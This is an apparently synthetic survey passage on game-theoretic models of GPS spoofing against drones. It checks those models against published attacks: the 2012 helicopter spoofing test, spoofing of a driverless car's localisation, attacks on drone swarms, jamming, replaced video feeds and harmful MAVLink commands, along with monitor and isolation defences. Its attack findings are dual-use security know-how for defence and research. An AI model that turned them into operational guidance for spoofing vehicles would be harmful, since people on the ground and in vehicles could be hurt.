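He and Parker tested the method on existing benchmark games. In most of them, they let every uncertain probability vary by 0.01 in either direction. In one game, a robot must reach its goal within a step limit without colliding with another robot. The table shows the probability of success the first robot can guarantee.

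| Grid | Step limit | Exact probabilities | Probabilities within ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 8 by 8 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 12 by 12 | 12 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

On the largest grid, an uncertainty of one percentage point in the probability of each outcome lowers the guarantee by ten points. In another benchmark, a radio must get at least half its messages through while an opponent jams its channels. Over 12 time slots, the same uncertainty lowers its guaranteed probability of success from 0.77 to 0.71.

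Using intervals adds a modest amount of computation. For games with two opposed players, the time stayed within a factor of two of the ordinary method. The largest game had 2.2 million states, about as many as the drone game with a horizon of eight moves. It was solved faster with intervals (4,261 seconds) than without (4,670 seconds) because the values converged in fewer rounds. None of the benchmarks involves GPS spoofing.

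On the smallest grid, the robot's reported minimum expected cost of reaching its goal falls from 4.55 to 4.39 when ranges replace the exact probabilities. The exact probabilities lie within those ranges, so a worst-case analysis should give a cost of at least 4.55. The lower figure therefore appears to be optimistic for the robot, and a designer who wanted to guarantee a maximum flight time would first have to check whether the analysis picks the probabilities that raise the cost or those that lower it. This problem does not affect the drone queries, which compute a maximum probability.

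The interval method guarantees a minimum over the whole range, but its strategy may be far from optimal for any particular value in it. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) proves a stronger kind of result for uncertainty about how much players value early payoffs over later ones. In every finite game between two opposed players, a single strategy is close to optimal for all sufficiently similar valuations. Neyman leaves robustness to errors in the transition probabilities as an open problem.

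### Errors that a range does not cover

He and Parker require the lower bound of every possible transition to be greater than zero, so nature can change how likely an outcome is, but not whether it is possible. If snow might make a checkpoint unrecognisable, the chance of a successful check there could be zero. A range that starts just above zero would still allow the drone to succeed eventually by trying repeatedly, so on a mission without a step limit, an impossible check could count as certain to succeed.

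Nature also makes a separate choice for each state and action, which can make the guarantee too pessimistic. Suppose some operators are right with probability 0.9 on roads and 0.7 on terrain, and the others with probability 0.7 on roads and 0.9 on terrain. A mission that needs one correct check of each kind succeeds with probability 0.63 whoever is on duty. The interval game uses the worst probability for each check, 0.7, and gives 0.49. This lower bound is valid, but a designer relying on it might reject a mission that meets the requirement.

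Repeated checks are a more serious problem, because the guarantee can be too high. If the probability of success is between 0.75 and 0.85 for each attempt, the interval game gives a chance of at least 0.94 that one of two attempts succeeds. But if the second attempt always fails when the first does, the true probability can be as low as 0.75. Adding a state that records the failed attempt, and giving the next attempt its own range, is better than the crude remedy of widening the range for every check. With a range of 0.05 to 0.85 for the second attempt, the guarantee falls to 0.76.

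A missed attack is harder to add to the model. In the simulator, operators dismissed 22 per cent of the real attacks as false alarms, but in the game a drone always notices when a check has failed. Widening the range around 0.78 would only change how often the drone receives a correct answer, so the game would need a third outcome, in which the operator confirms a false position. The drone could then no longer clear its list of orders after a confirmation, and that clearing keeps each leg of the mission small enough to compute.

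## Flight tests and recorded attacks compared with the game models

Elfar and colleagues, Bozkurt and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did not fly their computed strategies on a real drone under attack. Attacks on real drones and recordings from real vehicles can still test the assumptions behind the guarantees. The drone game of Elfar and colleagues makes five that matter here:

- the attacker can bend each move by at most one compass step
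- the attacker leaves at least the first move after each successful position check unaltered
- only one drone is involved
- the video in a geolocation task shows the ground below the drone
- the attacker never jams the satellite signal outright.

### Captures of real drones

In June 2012, a University of Texas team directed false GPS signals at its own small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the drone was hovering about 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from the transmitter. When the false signals made it appear to drift, its autopilot steered the opposite way. In the last three trials, the signals made the drone appear to rise, so the autopilot brought it down sharply. A safety pilot stood by to prevent a crash. *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates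 First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (University of Texas at Austin) calls this the first unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover is feasible.

The drone games use flat maps, so they cannot represent a forced descent. The test also casts doubt on the games' assumption that the drone's true cell cannot change during a position check. An attacker can push a drone away while it hovers for the operator to compare the video with the map. A cautious designer would therefore let the attacker move the drone during checks too.

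The drone's altimeter worked properly throughout, and the software took direct height measurements only from it. But the software also used the satellite receiver's vertical speed to predict height, and it gave the altimeter too little weight to stop false speed readings from forcing the drone down.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, continued this work with theory, simulations and a field test. They considered covert attacks, which try to evade both the receiver's checks and navigation software that can compare GPS with other sensors. Their analysis supports the basic premise of the games, that a drone can fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. They report less success in the field test, where the attackers gained only rudimentary control and the resulting navigation errors made the drone crash.

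In the games, an altered move always leaves the drone flying in a nearby cell. If the attacker could also crash the drone at any time, the worst-case probability of reaching the target would be 0 whatever the drone did. The published guarantees therefore apply to attackers who want to divert a drone, or who cannot crash it. Shepard and colleagues considered it easy to crash a drone with false signals but difficult to steer one precisely. Precise steering requires the attacker to know the drone's true position to within metres, in real time, and to estimate where it is trying to go.

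Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, which tested commercial drones from DJI and Autel in a controlled chamber. The drones were vulnerable, but taking full control required carefully adjusting the false signals in real time. Few real attackers could match the all-knowing attacker assumed in the games, so the games are conservative in this respect.

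The experiments do not support the assumption that the first move is unaltered. In the Texas test, the researchers arranged for the drone to start on genuine signals, and the false signals took over its receiver at once. A position check would have revealed the drone's true location without interrupting the false signals, so its next move would have been as exposed to them as the previous one.

How far the 2012 result applies to other drones depends on their defences. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the target as unprotected and the conditions as ideal. Shepard and colleagues stress that the drone was in its standard configuration, as sold, and represents models that police forces use. They recommended that civil drones weighing more than 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms) be shown to withstand four standard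 attack scenarios. Their own test drone, at about 10 pounds, would have been exempt. Passing these tests would also provide little evidence that a drone could withstand other kinds of attack.

*SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, describes a single-antenna receiver that can keep tracking the genuine satellite signals during an attack and estimate the true position from them. In a game, this receiver would act as a position check that needs no human operator. The designer would still have to measure how often it succeeds, including against attackers who know how it works.

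### Errors that grow faster than a fixed step

Driverless cars usually combine satellite positions with motion sensors and a laser scanner, whose readings the software matches to a detailed map. Shen, Won and colleagues tested whether false GPS positions could still mislead such a system in *Drift with Devil* (2020). They ran the positioning software of Apollo, the driving system in Baidu's robotaxis in China, on recordings of real drives in which they had replaced the satellite positions. On a local road, a sideways error of 0.9 metres puts the car off the road, and 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane.

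They first searched for the largest sideways error an attacker could cause in ten seconds. With artificial, noise-free sensor data, this error never exceeded 0.076 metres. With a real recording, it stayed below 0.9 metres in 76 per cent of the ten-second windows but exceeded 2 metres in 14 per cent.

If a designer built a game from the noise-free figure, with ten-second moves and a limit of 0.076 metres per move, the attacker would need 12 moves, or two minutes, to push the car off the road. On the real drive, a single move could be enough. If the windows were independent, the chance that at least one window in two minutes had an error above 2 metres would be 1 − 0.86¹², or about 84 per cent.

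Sensor noise is the deciding factor, because the software gives more weight to the satellite position when it is unsure of its own estimate and of the laser position. In every window where the error exceeded 3 metres, it grew by a factor of at least 1.3 with each satellite reading, or about 14 in ten seconds at one reading per second. With a fixed limit per step, the error can grow only in proportion to time.

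In these windows the software eventually rejected the genuine laser positions. Apollo treats a reading as an outlier if it is too far from the current estimate, and the false signals had moved that estimate away from the laser readings. According to the theorems on undetectable attacks, an unattacked sensor that responds to position limits the error, because a large disagreement raises an alarm. A system that discards the disagreeing reading without an alarm does not meet that condition.

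The full attack waits for moments when the software's position estimate is uncertain. Shen and colleagues tried it on six recordings, from every possible starting point in each. When the attack could last two minutes, it pushed the estimate far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of cases and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3 per cent. On average it took less than 35 seconds. Random false positions, tested on one recording, succeeded in only 3.7 and 0.2 per cent of cases respectively.

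The high figures come from picking, afterwards, the best of 180 attack settings for each recording. When the attacker had to choose the settings in advance from earlier observations, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 per cent.

This study used six recordings, and no real car left the road. Five of the recordings had no suitable map for the laser scanner, so Shen and colleagues assumed perfect laser positions, which made the attack harder. When they tested how the car's steering corrections would change the sensor data, the success rates changed by less than 4 per cent. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) argues that earlier studies have persistently overlooked the influence of vehicle dynamics on these attacks, so the figures may not carry over exactly to a moving car.

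A game can represent this kind of attack if its state records whether the software's confidence in its estimate is high or low. Confidence would change at random, and the attacker could shift the vehicle much further while it is low. Assuming the attacker knows the confidence level would be pessimistic, since a real attacker can only infer it from the vehicle's behaviour. The designer would need recordings from many drives to estimate how often confidence is low and how large the error can then become.

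### One spoofed drone in a swarm

A false position can also endanger vehicles whose own receivers work normally. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated swarms in which each drone broadcasts its position and adjusts its flight to its neighbours. They falsified one drone's position by 5 or 10 metres and used a search program to look for attack timings that would make another drone collide or get stuck. Collisions by the spoofed drone did not count. Without an attack, no mission ended in a collision.

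The table shows the percentage of 100 missions in which the program found such an attack. The Vicsek control program flies a formation past one obstacle to a destination, and the Olfati-Saber program explores an area with 14 obstacles.

| Control program | False position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49 | 65 | 94 |
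| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75 | 99 | 100 |

In one example, a spoofed drone seems to move away from the group. A neighbour turns towards it to keep the formation and hits an obstacle it would otherwise have avoided. The Vicsek program prioritises keeping formation over avoiding obstacles. The Olfati-Saber program does the reverse, but its drones sometimes stop in front of an obstacle, and others run into them. On average, the false signals had to last 8 seconds with the Vicsek program and just over one second with the Olfati-Saber program.

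Most detectors ignore errors of less than 10 metres because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. A position game would also treat a flight with such small errors as free of attack, because on a map with cells 100 metres wide, a drone 5 metres from its estimated position will usually be in the same cell as the estimate. These errors cause harm through the other drones' reactions, which a game with one drone leaves out.

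Adding the other drones would make the game far larger, because five drones on a 64-cell map have 64⁵, or more than a billion, combinations of true positions, even before the model includes their beliefs and orders. None of the games above that PRISM-games solved is nearly that large. A designer could instead require a minimum distance between drones that allows for the largest undetected error, though larger distances would make formation flight less useful.

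These results come from simulation only. Yao and colleagues left out wind and random signal errors, and both control programs rely on GPS positions alone to avoid collisions. A drone that could see its neighbours with a camera might avoid some of the crashes. The attacker also has to know the swarm's route, the position of the obstacle and the control program.

Assuming that only one drone is compromised may also be too optimistic. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack in which several synchronised transmitters send false satellite signals over a wide area. If an attacker can spoof all the vehicles in an area at once, a drone cannot rely on its neighbours' satellite positions to detect its own error.

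### Jamming and false video

Jamming drowns out the satellite signal instead of imitating it, as spoofing does. Yao and colleagues cite a Hong Kong drone show where GPS jamming caused 46 drones to crash. Elfar and colleagues leave aggressive attacks to existing detectors, but a detector only shows that the signal is gone, and the drone still needs a safe way to fly without it. Shepard and colleagues judged a sophisticated spoofing device to be orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer.

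The game of Udupa and colleagues is closer to this case because its attacker blocks sensors and the drone knows which ones, but the game does not include false readings. Modeling an attacker who jams one signal and then falsifies another therefore requires moves from both games.

An Iranian engineer described an attack of this kind after Iran captured a US surveillance drone in December 2011. The engineer said Iran jammed the drone's communication links and then sent false GPS positions that led it to land in Iran. Yang and colleagues list the capture as a successful spoofing attack. Shepard and colleagues call the claim highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are very hard to fake. The incident is therefore weak evidence for what attackers can do.

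Better records exist for ships. Shen and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016. Spoofing on this scale is clearly practical outside the laboratory, but we can't tell from the count how many of these attacks would have escaped a detector or how far any ship went off course.

ASSURE, a university alliance that does drone research for the US Federal Aviation Administration, treats the different attacks together in its *A44 Final Report* (2021). The report recommends better protection against signal loss, jamming and spoofing for both GPS and ADS-B, the radio system through which aircraft broadcast their positions. Much of its test data also came from simulated flights.

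The geolocation task depends on the assumption that the camera feed is genuine. Yang and colleagues describe a 2016 demonstration in which Aaron Luo replaced the video on the controller screen of a DJI Phantom III with a picture. A still picture would probably not deceive an operator who expects to see moving ground, but the demonstration showed that the video link could be manipulated.

If an attacker could show the operator convincing video of the ground at the reported position, the video would match the map and the operator would confirm the false position. The model's check probabilities would no longer apply, because the true cell would not affect what the operator sees. Authenticating the video would prevent an attacker on the radio link from replacing it, but not one who had taken over the software that produces it.

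### Harmful commands in valid messages

Ground stations control many drones through MAVLink, a protocol with more than 300 commands. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) study messages that follow the protocol and come from an authenticated sender but damage the drone. The sender could be a disgruntled employee or an attacker who has taken over the ground station. Here "stealthy" means that each message looks legitimate, even if a detector would flag the vehicle's movements.

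The position games do not cover these attacks, because the drone's satellite receiver can be entirely accurate. The altered-command game of Bozkurt and colleagues does not cover them either, since its attacker can only replace one compass direction with another. Amorim and colleagues examine three cases:

- **Unsafe settings.** The PX4 autopilot lets the ground station change 200 settings during flight and checks each against its own limits. Some combinations are dangerous even though every value is within its limits. Earlier researchers found that, with certain other settings high, a maximum tilt rate barely above the default was enough to crash the drone.
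- **Commands at the wrong time.** ArduPilot's documentation says that a drone should not open its parachute while climbing. The software does not enforce this, and researchers were able to open the parachute during a climb.
- **Leftover waypoints.** Some software mishandles a mission when the number of waypoints differs from the number announced. In one incident without an attacker, a drone abandoned its second mission and began to follow the first, because it had kept waypoints that the pilot believed it had discarded.

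The defence combines two existing methods. A monitor called DATUM checks each command against written rules before the flight software receives it. The rules can limit combinations of settings, require certain conditions before the parachute opens, and require exactly the announced number of waypoints, with no repeats. The monitor alone cannot stop an attacker who has broken into the drone's network software and can send messages that bypass the monitor. The second method blocks this bypass by running the network software and the flight software in separate compartments on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a formal proof of isolation.

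An earlier project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used seL4 to keep attackers who broke into one part of a drone's software from reaching the rest. It checked only the format of messages, so a valid but harmful command still got through.

Amorim and colleagues tested the combined system with ArduPilot and PX4 in simulation. They sent 5,000 to 10,000 messages in each set-up while a simulated drone flew a circuit of 25 waypoints. The table shows the memory used and the average message delay.

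| Set-up | ArduPilot: memory (MB) | Delay (ms) | PX4: memory (MB) | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 38.5 | 3.4 | 89.7 | 1.0 |
| With isolation | 71.2 | 3.8 | 121.1 | 6.7 |
| With isolation and monitor | 85.3 | 4.1 | 135.1 | 6.9 |

The monitor adds about 0.25 milliseconds. Most of the extra delay in PX4 comes from passing messages between the compartments, and Amorim and colleagues expect a more careful implementation to reduce it. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 10 centimetres in 6.9 milliseconds, so the delay hardly matters for commands from the ground. The extra memory could matter more on a small drone, since it more than doubles what ArduPilot needs.

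The monitor detected all three attacks. This is a modest test, because the researchers had written rules for exactly these cases. They did not measure how many unknown harmful messages would get through or how often the monitor would block a legitimate one. They mention that a skilled pilot might deliberately break a rule, for example by opening the parachute early to avoid a head-on collision.

The seL4 proof covers the separation of the compartments. If the configuration file is correct, a program can use only the memory assigned to it, so an attacker who controls the network software cannot read or change the flight software's memory or take over its execution. The proof doesn't cover errors in the flight software, which Amorim and colleagues assume the attacker has not compromised, and it doesn't show that the monitor's rules are adequate. It also doesn't protect against GPS spoofing,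 because false satellite signals enter through the receiver and the isolated flight software processes them as usual.

Adequate rules are hard to write. Amorim and colleagues give an example rule that limits the maximum tilt rate to the product of three other settings, each multiplied by a weight that they suggest finding by automated testing. One of those settings is zero by default, so the limit would be zero whatever the weights, and the monitor would reject every positive tilt rate, including the default. With positive weights, the limit also rises as the three settings rise, although high values of two of them made the drone crash.

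A designer could use such a monitor to extend the games to cover commands. The attacker's moves would be all the messages the rules allow, and the isolation proof would justify leaving out all others if the configuration was correct and the flight software intact. The model checker could then search for harmful sequences of permitted messages, such as a series of small changes to the settings.
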